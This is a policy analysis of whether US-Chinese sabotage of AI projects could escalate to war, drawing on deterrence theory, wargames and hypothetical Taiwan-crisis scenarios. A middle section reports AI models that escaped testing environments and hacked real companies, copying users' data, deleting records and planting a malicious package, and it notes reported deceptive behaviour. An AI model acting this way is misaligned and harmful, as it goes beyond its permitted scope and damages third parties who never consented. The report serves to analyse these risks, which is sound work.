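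Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also doubts that superior intelligence would guarantee victory in conventional war. Competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was brilliant but could have ended with the German army encircled. A better intelligence might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been risky. Fast-moving drone swarms would need constant replacement, and factory output would limit how quickly they could be replaced. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan for reasons other than a lack of military strength.

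AI may also take time to change the balance of power. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) notes that AGI would be an information technology, with no military effect until someone connected it to weapons or infrastructure. An essay from the Modern War Institute contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose power everyone could see at once. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread.

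A declining state has less to gain from fighting if its losses come slowly. Suppose the share in the model's first case still fell from 0.5 to 0.1, but in eight equal steps instead of one. The loss from waiting would drop from 2.0 to about 1.15, less than the 1.5 lost by fighting, so the state would no longer gain from war.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in a paper that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction. If a state thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it could feel overwhelming pressure to strike first.

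Other contributors expected slower progress. Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, did not expect it before the 2030s. AI has since advanced at a pace closer to Brundage's forecast. That weakens the case that governments will have decades to prepare, but it doesn't refute Fearon's argument, which applies even to superintelligence because the weapons it designs would still take time to build.

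The sceptics have the better argument about conquest, but their case is weaker on cyber operations, which an AI could carry out without new factories. Weisiger thinks this is where AI could most plausibly far outperform people, but expects protected systems to limit the damage. A state could also lose a great deal without being conquered, for instance if its rival came to dominate the world economy. Fearon's theory requires only that the state fear a much worse peace.

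### What leaders would believe

Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders think AI can do than on what it can actually do. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, with disastrous results, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might feel similar desperation if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. He therefore advises Washington not to exaggerate AI's military potential. But companies that want investment have strong incentives to exaggerate it, and their claims are heard more widely than the government's.

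Mueller observes that deterrence usually works and that leaders tend to avoid risks they know to be large, so he is not predicting war. China might also follow closely behind American companies and put their discoveries to better use. It would then have good reason to steal American research but little reason to sabotage it.

Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes moving through this period quickly, with enough openness for rivals to follow each other's progress. Openness is the difficult part, because a state that thinks it is winning has reason to hide how. Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments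 to neglect safety.

Leaders may not recognise a decisive shift in time. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that rivals will reach major milestones at about the same time, and that commercial publicity will keep breakthroughs fairly visible. They think uncertainty about the size and duration of any lead would discourage dramatic action. These are assumptions rather than findings, and breakthroughs will become less visible if companies keep their best models for internal use.

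The Modern War Institute essay is more doubtful. After the first Soviet nuclear test, aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles that revealed the explosion, yet some American officials still refused to believe it. No similar instrument could detect superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* concludes that intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. But Debs and Monteiro's work suggests that leaders may act on suspicion when they fear proof would come too late.

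### How the victim would see it

By the same reasoning, a state whose project has been sabotaged but that still expects to win the race has a strong reason to absorb a limited attack, because it could lose everything it would gain by waiting if it went to war. In the model's first case, the rising state expects its share to grow from 0.5 to 0.9. Sabotage that removed a quarter of that shift would still leave it much better off than today, with 0.8.

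A victim that thinks it has lost the race because of the attack becomes the declining state. With the same weight on the future and the same cost of war, it would have reason to fight if it expected its share to fall below 0.2. In the model, then, a wide range of damage would satisfy the attacker without giving the victim reason to fight.

Real saboteurs could not count on staying within that range. Hackers struggle to control how much damage they do, and a victim that finds one intrusion can't be sure there are no others. In a close race, a few months' delay might make the leader lose. Both governments may also believe they are falling behind, in which case no amount of sabotage would reassure them both.

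The danger also depends on who attacks whom, because sabotage by the country leading in AI may be more likely to provoke force than sabotage by the country that is behind. If China sabotaged a project in the United States, Washington could probably absorb the loss as long as it kept its lead. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is hard to cripple because it is large and diverse. An American attack on a Chinese project would hit a country that may already fear it is losing. Burdette and Demelash also consider this motive in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking whether states might fight to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

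The victim could respond by sabotaging the attacker's AI, which would be less dangerous than bombing. But Mueller warns that the threat of equal damage may not deter a state that is behind in AI, because it would gladly give up its own weaker project to stop the leader's. To deter such a state, the victim would have to threaten something worse, and might then feel obliged to carry out the threat.

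A more stabilising response would be to make sabotage less damaging. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, whatever course the race takes. Backup copies and spare computing capacity would help a victim recover from an attack, and so reduce its fear that waiting means losing. They would also make it harder for sabotage to reduce the expected shift in power enough to satisfy an attacker that was considering war.

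## How an attack on an AI project would differ from past cyber operations

Sabotage that an AI laboratory could repair within a week would provoke little retaliation, but it would also gain the attacker little. The risk of escalation therefore depends partly on details such as whether anyone would notice the damage and how long it would last. There is no public case of the United States or China sabotaging the other's leading AI projects, so these details have to be inferred from how laboratories work and from attacks on similar targets.

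| Feature | AI sabotage compared with most past operations | Effect on the chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Easier to mistake for an ordinary fault | Lower |
| Duration of harm | Quick repairs, but perhaps a permanent loss of position | Higher in a close race |
| Ease of recovery | Easy for a model with saved copies, slow for damaged hardware | Lower for models, higher for hardware |
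| Civilian and commercial damage | Narrow for one training run, wide for a shared data centre | Depends on the target |
| Private ownership | Common in past operations too | Slightly lower in the United States, probably not in China |
| Need to repeat the attack | Greater, because the project continues | Higher |

Everyone affected by a power cut notices it, but a laboratory might blame a bug for a sabotaged training run, since runs sometimes fail without sabotage. A government can't retaliate for an attack that nobody discovers. Engineers who expect sabotage, however, may also blame a rival for a bug.

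Developers save copies of a model as they train it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent a race to superintelligence, points out that developers who find sabotage can go back to the last copy they trust. The laboratory then loses roughly the time since that copy, plus the time it spends investigating. Sabotage discovered after three days might set the laboratory back a week, while sabotage that stayed hidden for two months would set it back more than two months. The victim would therefore learn of the most harmful attacks only after the loss was large.

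After an attack, restoring trust in a model may take longer than restoring the model itself. Oscar Delaney of IAPS notes that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the US government afraid to use them for military work. The attack would be harder to dismiss because the victim could not be sure it had recovered.

An attack on an AI project would do more harm to civilians if the data centre it hit also ran everyday services, as some do. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's equivalent of Google. Russians then had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around, according to *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, a Council on Foreign Relations article. A cyberattack that shut down a shared data centre could cause similar disruption and put the government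 under pressure to respond.

Private companies own the leading American AI projects. Hackers have attacked companies for years without starting a war, and a president can treat such an attack as a crime. China's government would find that harder. China's leading AI firms have close ties to the government and must assist it on demand, as Jason Ross Arnold notes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), so Beijing may see little difference between an attack on one of them and an attack on the state.

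### Whether cyber sabotage could work

The less effective sabotage is, the more often an attacker would have to repeat it, and critics of MAIM doubt that it would do more than slow a project. MIRI observes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference long before the run ends. Destroying hardware with malware would also be difficult. Stuxnet broke only a fraction of Iran's centrifuges, AI chips vary in design and belong to several operators, and staff who noticed the damage could turn off the power.

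The MIRI essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly. In the games the essay's author had seen, even missile strikes did not halt AI development. This is weak evidence, because a game's outcome depends on what its designers and players assume about sabotage.

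In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven conditions. They find four missing: a clear line that triggers a response, good visibility of the threat, clear attribution, and a shared understanding of how the system works. They consider the other three doubtful, including whether an attack would succeed. A company could rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. It could also advance in steps so small that no single one seemed to justify an attack.

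They also doubt that China would risk such an attack. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Washington could reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. Such a promise might deter an attack, but a president who had made it would find it hard to ignore even a minor intrusion.

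Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, focuses on how little each side can see of the other's AI progress. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model it had built relatively cheaply, partly through better algorithms. Washington might also order sabotage by mistake after seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service. Arnold worries that each government, knowing the other might strike on poor evidence, would feel pressure to strike first.

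Sabotage that hit the wrong target could be especially hard for the victim to interpret. Chinese officials who knew that the damaged project was an ordinary cloud service would look for another reason for the attack and might conclude that Washington was preparing for war.

Delaney later put numbers on the argument for MAIM, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Each estimate assumes that the previous claims are true:

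- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States developed superintelligence (about 70%).
- China would take action that delayed American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The same estimates imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack effectively and the United States would refuse to back down. Refusal would not necessarily lead to war, because American companies might continue in underground or scattered data centres. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and the second estimate covers everything from hacking to nuclear strikes, so they can't show how likely cyber sabotage is to succeed.

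### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation after an attack. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so a saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike. The saboteur doesn't need to be identified either, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back regardless of who would carry it out.

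Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A determined rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow its research. If it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would learn that it was bent on dominance. They propose that sabotage should be triggered by an "intelligence recursion", in which huge numbers of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to intervene. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines, as it seems to have done for the American power grid.

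They point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax. These are good reasons to think a major power could do some damage, but the difficulty of putting data centres underground matters more for bombing than for malware.

Hendrycks and Khoja's claim about attribution is persuasive for deterrence but less so for escalation. After an attack, a government that can't be certain who was responsible may blame its main rival. They respond to worries about escalation by arguing that the race to superintelligence would create these dangers even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are partly right, because fear of a rival's future power already gives states a motive for sabotage. But MAIM could increase the danger if it persuaded leaders that such attacks were manageable.

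They compare MAIM to America's pre-emptive efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Five months after they wrote, those efforts led to renewed war with Iran, which is far less able than China to retaliate.

### Weak attacks and strong attacks

If the critics are right that sabotage would only cause delays, each attack would look much like the hacks that states have tolerated. The victim could restore its model, tighten its security and perhaps hack back. But its project would continue, so the attacker would have to accept that, try again or use something stronger.

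To illustrate the choice a government would face, suppose it wants to hold a rival back by a year and each operation has a 20% chance of discovery. Both numbers are invented.

| Delay from each operation | Operations needed | Chance that the victim discovers at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 93% |
| 2 months | 6 | 74% |
| 6 months | 2 | 36% |
| 12 months | 1 | 20% |

The victim would almost certainly discover a campaign of small attacks, and would then know that its rival was trying to hold it back permanently. A single large attack would be riskier than the table suggests. Under Maschmeyer's trilemma, more severe operations are slower or harder to control, which would probably make the victim more likely to discover one. A victim that did so would have lost a year in a race it considered decisive, and no recorded cyber operation shows how a great power would respond to that.

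MIRI concludes that a state that can't make its rival's project fail may have to threaten things unrelated to AI, such as other industries or infrastructure. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment and generally consider it less stable than deterrence by denial, which works by convincing the rival that it will not succeed.

Leaving laboratories easier to hack could help avoid physical attacks. IAPS lists this as an option for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, since a rival that can hack a project has less need to bomb it. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise against protection that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Both suggestions conflict with Frelinger and Mueller's advice to make American AI more resilient. Weak security would also make theft easier, and it would do little to calm a victim that had just lost a training run.

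Physical attacks on data centres have done lasting damage. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that the Amazon sites Iran had struck in the Gulf that March were still offline. Amazon said the same month that it could not restore data held only at two of the three sites, although most customers had recovered using backups or copies elsewhere.

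Russia and Ukraine have also struck each other's data centres. Between 8 and 18 October, Ukraine hit five in Russia, and most experts expect repairs to take months or years, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). Yandex had practised for the loss of one of its six data centres but lost three in four days. CFR notes that Yandex's supercomputers used American chips that Russia can't easily replace.

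These attacks took place during wars, so they don't show whether bombing a data centre would start one. They do show that a light drone can cause longer-lasting damage than almost any known hack. If a government's cyber sabotage failed, both it and its rival would know this.

### How AI changes hacking

Human labour has limited cyber operations. In the CNAS report *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) writes that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. Borghard and Lonergan give one reason this leads to restraint: a victim often has no attack ready, and tempers cool while it waits. AI that could carry out an entire operation would remove much of the delay and weaken this reason for restraint. Withers warns that attacks at machine speed would also leave people less able to de-escalate.

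Withers thinks AI could favour attackers. The most capable models are expensive to run, so a defender may not be able to afford to use them across its whole network, while an attacker can concentrate on one valuable target. Unreliable AI is also less of a problem for an attacker that doesn't care about collateral damage. But defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, and Withers does not consider the outcome settled.

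*Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports a calmer view from about fifty experts who met in July 2025. They thought AI had so far changed hacking only gradually, because older methods still worked well for criminals and states. AI systems could then complete hour-long software tasks about half the time. The experts also said that AI had learned to get around safeguards only in controlled experiments, not in real cyber incidents.

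That picture was soon out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By the summer of 2026, AI models had broken into real companies that no one had ordered them to attack.

### When an accident looks like an attack

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the system had run the intrusion from start to finish and reached some internal data and login credentials. Five days later, by the dates in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI identified the intruder as its own models, which had escaped from a test.

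Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Two of the victims had not noticed (Chan 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). In August, Anthropic identified a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

In all four cases, the models were attempting a hacking exercise. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that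 the targets were real, but had not tried to hide what they did.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026) reports that the institute also found deceptive behaviour by both companies' models.

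If the company with the unlucky name had been a Chinese AI laboratory, investigators in Beijing would have found an American AI system copying data and deleting records. Nothing inside the network would have shown that it was there by mistake. The American company could say so, but a government that had ordered the sabotage could say the same. Independent investigators might settle the matter by examining the American company's records. Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, broad access for this purpose, but their initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and a crisis might not last that long.

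Governments may have similar accidents when they use AI for hacking. An agency might send an AI system to copy a rival's files and later learn that it had also deleted some. If the victim took the deletion for sabotage, the agency would have escalated by accident. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models still did so roughly 30% of the time.

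The companies disclosed these incidents themselves. A bill introduced in the US Congress that July would let the government order powerful models to be shut down, but its reporting rules would exempt events during structured testing. A foreign government would be even less sure of being told about an accident before its own investigators found it.

### Officials facing an attack of unknown origin

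RAND ran four exercises, starting in spring 2025, that show how much depends on identifying the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts vehicles, robots and infrastructure across the United States. The fifty participants, including 17 current or former government officials, played the president's senior security advisers. At first, nobody could tell them who was responsible.

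Participants said an attack by China would be an act of war, and thought it would call for a forceful response to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop it spreading. The United States could hardly ask for Beijing's help while mobilising against it. Participants also leaned towards more aggressive responses because they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

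A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own. A president who had already mobilised against China would have started a confrontation with the country whose help the United States now needed most urgently.

The exercises are weak evidence about how states would respond to a corrupted training run, which would be unlikely to kill anyone. Smith and colleagues do not count how many participants favoured each response, and two-thirds of the participants were analysts. Still, the participants were ready to call a Chinese attack an act of war, whereas the American teams in the Naval War College games showed restraint.

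Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Participants also wanted a way to tell an accidental AI attack from a deliberate one, and a back channel to Beijing set up in advance.

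## AI sabotage discovered during a Taiwan crisis

Neither the United States nor China appears to have said publicly how it would treat an attack on an AI project, so any prediction of either government's response has to start from its statements about cyber attacks in general. The United States has said more than China about when a cyber attack would justify force.

### What each government has said about cyber attacks and force

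In 2011 the White House reserved the right to answer hostile acts in cyberspace by any necessary means, including military force. Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, said in a 2012 speech that a cyber operation causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force. His examples were a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area, and planes that crashed because hackers had interfered with air traffic control. The United States also holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, whereas many other governments hold that only the gravest attacks can.

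Koh's examples all involve physical harm, so a corrupted training run would probably fall outside them. But he also said the target, the attacker's intent and the context matter. During a blockade of Taiwan, a government lawyer who wanted to justify a forceful response could argue that the context made the sabotage part of a larger attack.

According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, the "significant consequences" that required presidential approval under President Obama's 2012 directive on cyber operations included serious economic damage to the United States as well as loss of life. The directive governed American hacking, not the response to other countries' hacking, but it suggests that officials took economic harm seriously even when no one died.

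The US threshold for using nuclear weapons is vaguer. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using them after a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack", such as one on civilian infrastructure or nuclear command systems. It left open whether a cyberattack could qualify. The 2022 review dropped the examples but still said that nuclear weapons help deter a narrow range of high-consequence non-nuclear attacks. An AI data centre might count as civilian infrastructure, but Beijing would probably not believe that Washington would start a nuclear war over an attack on one.

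China has published no comparable threshold for cyber attacks. In a 2021 position paper, its government urged caution in applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace, saying it did not want cyberspace to become a new battlefield. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, although some Chinese strategists have debated whether a conventional attack on its nuclear forces would release it from that promise.

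Chinese military writers see no clear line between peacetime and wartime hacking. Buchanan and Cunningham quote a 2017 book from China's National Defense University, which says that cyber warfare already exists in peacetime, grows more intense when war is imminent, and often "directly merges into actual war". Two other military authors wrote that armies plant backdoors in enemy networks so early that it is very hard to say when a war begins. An officer trained on such books might take American code found during a Taiwan crisis as a sign that war was close, but might also be less shocked to find it, because the books treat such intrusions as normal.

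### Public accusations

The American and Chinese governments now accuse each other of hacking fairly often. The most serious American complaint is about Volt Typhoon's intrusions into American infrastructure. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged these intrusions at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that the Americans present took the remarks as a warning over Taiwan. If they were right, Beijing has already linked the hacking to Taiwan, and American officials would probably do the same in a crisis.

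CSIS also cites Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft said in 2025 had tried to break into IT suppliers to reach their customers. An AI company could be vulnerable to such an attack even if its own security were good. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

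Buchanan and Cunningham noted in 2020 that China had not publicly acknowledged any specific intrusion by a foreign state into its government or military networks. China has since spoken more openly about foreign hacking. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and accused them of hacking the Asian Winter Games. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and warned that disruption there could affect finance, power and communications.

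None of these accusations caused a military crisis, so both governments can evidently tolerate a lot of public blame in calm times. But because China is willing to go public, Washington could not count on Beijing to keep quiet about sabotage.

### Hotlines and the new AI channel

The two countries' presidents have had a hotline since 1998 and their defence ministries since 2008, but China has not always answered. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, Chinese officials ignored the US ambassador's calls for hours. China suspended several military channels after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and its defence minister refused a call in 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China may well use silence to show displeasure again during a Taiwan crisis, when talking would be most useful.

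When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that a working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Russian magazine *Profil*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the talks by mid-November. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the memorandum.

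The two governments have also made some progress on the AI channel that Trump and Xi told their representatives in May to set up. They held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent then proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the proposal left out the dispute over chip exports. Days later, at the Washington summit, the two governments approved a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

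Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public documents still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical event for an attack.

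Even a well-run channel would help more with accidents than with sabotage. If an American AI system entered a Chinese laboratory's network by mistake, a prompt warning might be believable because it would arrive before Chinese investigators found the intrusion. After sabotage, the accused government would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. The victim could still use the channel to demand that the hacking stop, or to explain that it was disconnecting its computers to clean them, not to prepare for war.

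Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This addresses the danger that an AI system might start a war by itself. It would not rule out sabotage that a president approved, and an intelligence agency might not consider hacking a laboratory a major military operation.

### The exercise with members of Congress

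In the July 2026 exercise, members of Congress played against Red Kraken, an AI agent acting as Beijing. The scenario was close to the one considered here because China was quarantining Taiwan. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets and won a target if it had three more tokens there than the other side. Five targets were parts of the transport system, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved AI or information, such as logistics software and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads).

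The game had three moves:

1. The American team spread its defences across transport and AI targets. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while railways and airports kept running.
2. The Americans protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT companies that connect shippers, terminals and government customers.
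3. The Americans still had many targets to defend. Red Kraken attacked undefended AI logistics software, going after training data, model inputs and the procedures by which people approve decisions.

The rules probably helped Red Kraken by letting it choose last. In an invented example, each side has 30 tokens and the defenders put three on each of the ten targets. An attacker that could see this would need six tokens to win a target, so it could win five of the ten. The result is stronger evidence for the advantage of choosing last than for Chinese hackers' ability to close a port for several days.

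The exercise tested American defences and mobilisation, not whether Washington would retaliate, and Red Kraken did not attack a company's AI project. The closest it came was in the third move, when it tried to slow the movement of troops and supplies by corrupting data used by AI systems.

The exercise is relevant to AI sabotage mainly for what it suggests about the demands on leaders' attention. In their CSIS account of it, Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding write that even a short disruption would occupy senior officials while they worked out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or beginning an attack. If an AI laboratory reported sabotage that week, the same officials would have to interpret that too.

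### A corrupted training run, discovered months later

No such crisis has happened, so this case and the next two are hypothetical. They compare what would follow if cyber operations are inherently restrained, if they are part of an intelligence contest, or if whether they escalate depends on circumstances.

Suppose an American agency corrupts the training data of a leading Chinese laboratory in the spring. The new model performs worse than expected, and managers blame their own engineers. In the autumn, China quarantines Taiwan, and the laboratory checks its systems more thoroughly and finds the tampering.

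Beijing would know the sabotage was months old, so the crisis could not have prompted it. It would suspect the United States, which had the skill and a motive. But it would not know whether the same hackers had also tampered with models the Chinese military used. It would mainly fear that Washington was trying to secure AI dominance by stealth. It would have less reason to fear an imminent attack, unless military systems turned out to be affected.

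If hacking is inherently restrained, China would repair the model and perhaps hack back, because the sabotage had killed nobody. Past operations support this prediction, although none of them targeted a project of this kind. If hacking is an intelligence contest, China would respond similarly but more secretly. Iran's behaviour after Stuxnet fits this prediction, though Iran was much weaker than China.

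If whether hacking leads to escalation depends on circumstances, an important one would be whether China still expected to catch up in AI. If it did, it would have little reason to fight over a setback. But if Chinese leaders decided that the sabotage had made them lose the AI race, they might expect their position to get worse with time and become less willing to compromise over Taiwan while their ships were already in place. This prediction comes from the theory of preventive war, and there is no known case of hacking having that effect.

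This is probably the least dangerous of the cases, because striking the United States would not undo harm already done. China would more likely speed up its AI programme, as Iran did with its nuclear programme after the attack on Natanz in April 2021. China would also have less reason to believe anything Washington told it through the AI channel.

### An old intrusion found during a blockade

Suppose Chinese ships are blockading Taiwan and an American AI company discovers that hackers have been in its network for a year. The hackers have copied files but damaged nothing.

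American officials could find out which systems the hackers had reached and might recognise Chinese tools, but they would not know what the access was for. The hackers might be stealing a model, waiting to sabotage the next training run, or preparing to disable AI systems that the American military uses. The last is realistic because the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies in 2025. Washington could therefore fear both a Chinese bid for AI dominance and the start of a war.

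The age of the intrusion would be slightly reassuring, because access that is a year old and well hidden looks more like patient spying. Buchanan and Cunningham suggest that hackers who broke in during a crisis, or just before one, may want to use their access to influence it. They add that an intrusion that is easy to find may be the work of someone who intended to attack soon and did not take the time to hide. But a 2015 book by Chinese military authors says that a cyber attack can have significant effects only after ample preparation, so old, well-hidden access also fits a planned attack.

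If the restraint view is right, Washington would not use force over an intrusion that had done no damage. Its restraint over Volt Typhoon is the best evidence for this. If the intelligence-contest view is right, the company would quietly expel the hackers or leave false files for them to steal. The muted response to the theft of federal personnel records in 2015 supports that prediction.

Both precedents come from peacetime, so proponents of the conditional view would doubt that they apply to a crisis. Healey and Jervis would expect officials to be much more suspicious during a blockade and more tempted to act first. Their argument is plausible, but no intrusion discovered during a crisis has led to the use of force.

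Discovering sabotage at an AI company is also less dangerous than a similar discovery in a military command network, because the company can pause its training runs, disconnect its computers and search them. It would lose time in the AI race, but this would not weaken the country's defences unless the military had come to rely on its models. Military commanders cannot switch off their communications for a week in the middle of a crisis, so they may feel pressure to act before an enemy shuts those communications down.

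The danger of escalation would rise if investigators found related intrusions at ports, telephone companies and air bases. Officials would then probably treat the AI company as one target in a campaign against American mobilisation. Any forceful response would be to the whole campaign, and might have happened even without the sabotage of the AI company.

### A disabled data centre and a public accusation

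Finally, suppose that a week into the blockade, malware wrecks the power and cooling equipment of one of the largest AI data centres in the United States. This would be hard, but a major power with enough preparation might manage it. A security company publishes evidence against China before the White House has decided what to say, and American intelligence agencies agree that China was responsible.

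US officials would know that the damage was serious, that China had probably caused it, and that voters and allies were waiting for a response. An attack on a leading AI company's main data centre would look like an attempt to win the AI race and, because of its timing, like part of a war over Taiwan.

This attack could also meet Koh's test, because it physically destroyed machinery. If the hackers had only locked the data centre's files, government lawyers would find it harder to call the attack a use of force, even if the company lost as much time.

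The restraint view still predicts that the president would not bomb China, and the Naval War College games and Kreps and Schneider's survey both support that prediction. The intelligence-contest view helps little here, because an open and destructive attack between great powers is unlike ordinary spying. Rovner's exception for attacks on infrastructure would apply only if the damage threatened civilians, for instance because hospitals depended on the same data centre.

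The conditional view predicts that force is more likely in this case than in the others. The best evidence for this view is that RAND's participants were ready to call a Chinese cyberattack an act of war. However, the attack in that scenario was deadly, and an attack on a data centre might kill nobody.

The evidence makes an American air strike on the Chinese mainland look unlikely. A president who wanted to respond forcefully would have easier options near Taiwan, such as ordering the navy to escort merchant ships through the blockade or giving commanders more freedom to fire on Chinese vessels. Either could lead to a battle, and the sabotage would then have helped cause a war that appeared to be entirely about Taiwan. This may be the most plausible way for AI sabotage to lead to force, and a study of direct retaliation alone would miss it.

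If the United States had disabled a Chinese data centre instead, the prediction would be even less certain, because the surveys and games provide almost no evidence about how Chinese leaders behave. Beijing could control Chinese newspapers' coverage of the attack, but foreign customers might notice the outage.

### Reasons to hold back

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason for restraint, but they discourage large attacks more than small ones. Each government may feel safe taking a limited step because it expects the other to fear nuclear war too, and several limited steps can add up to a serious battle.

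Both governments would also need their forces for Taiwan, and any missiles or hacking tools used to retaliate for sabotage of a laboratory would not be available there. Leaders may not have time for a damaged AI model, just as Taiwan overshadowed the poisoning in Chicago in CSIS's 2025 game. But haste could also lead them to accept the first explanation they hear, which during a blockade would probably be the most hostile one.

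The victim could also keep the attack secret, as Carson's theory would predict. A Chinese laboratory would probably stay silent if Beijing told it to, but an American company might have to disclose the attack. In 2023 US regulators required listed companies to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it mattered to investors, although the attorney general could allow a delay for national security.

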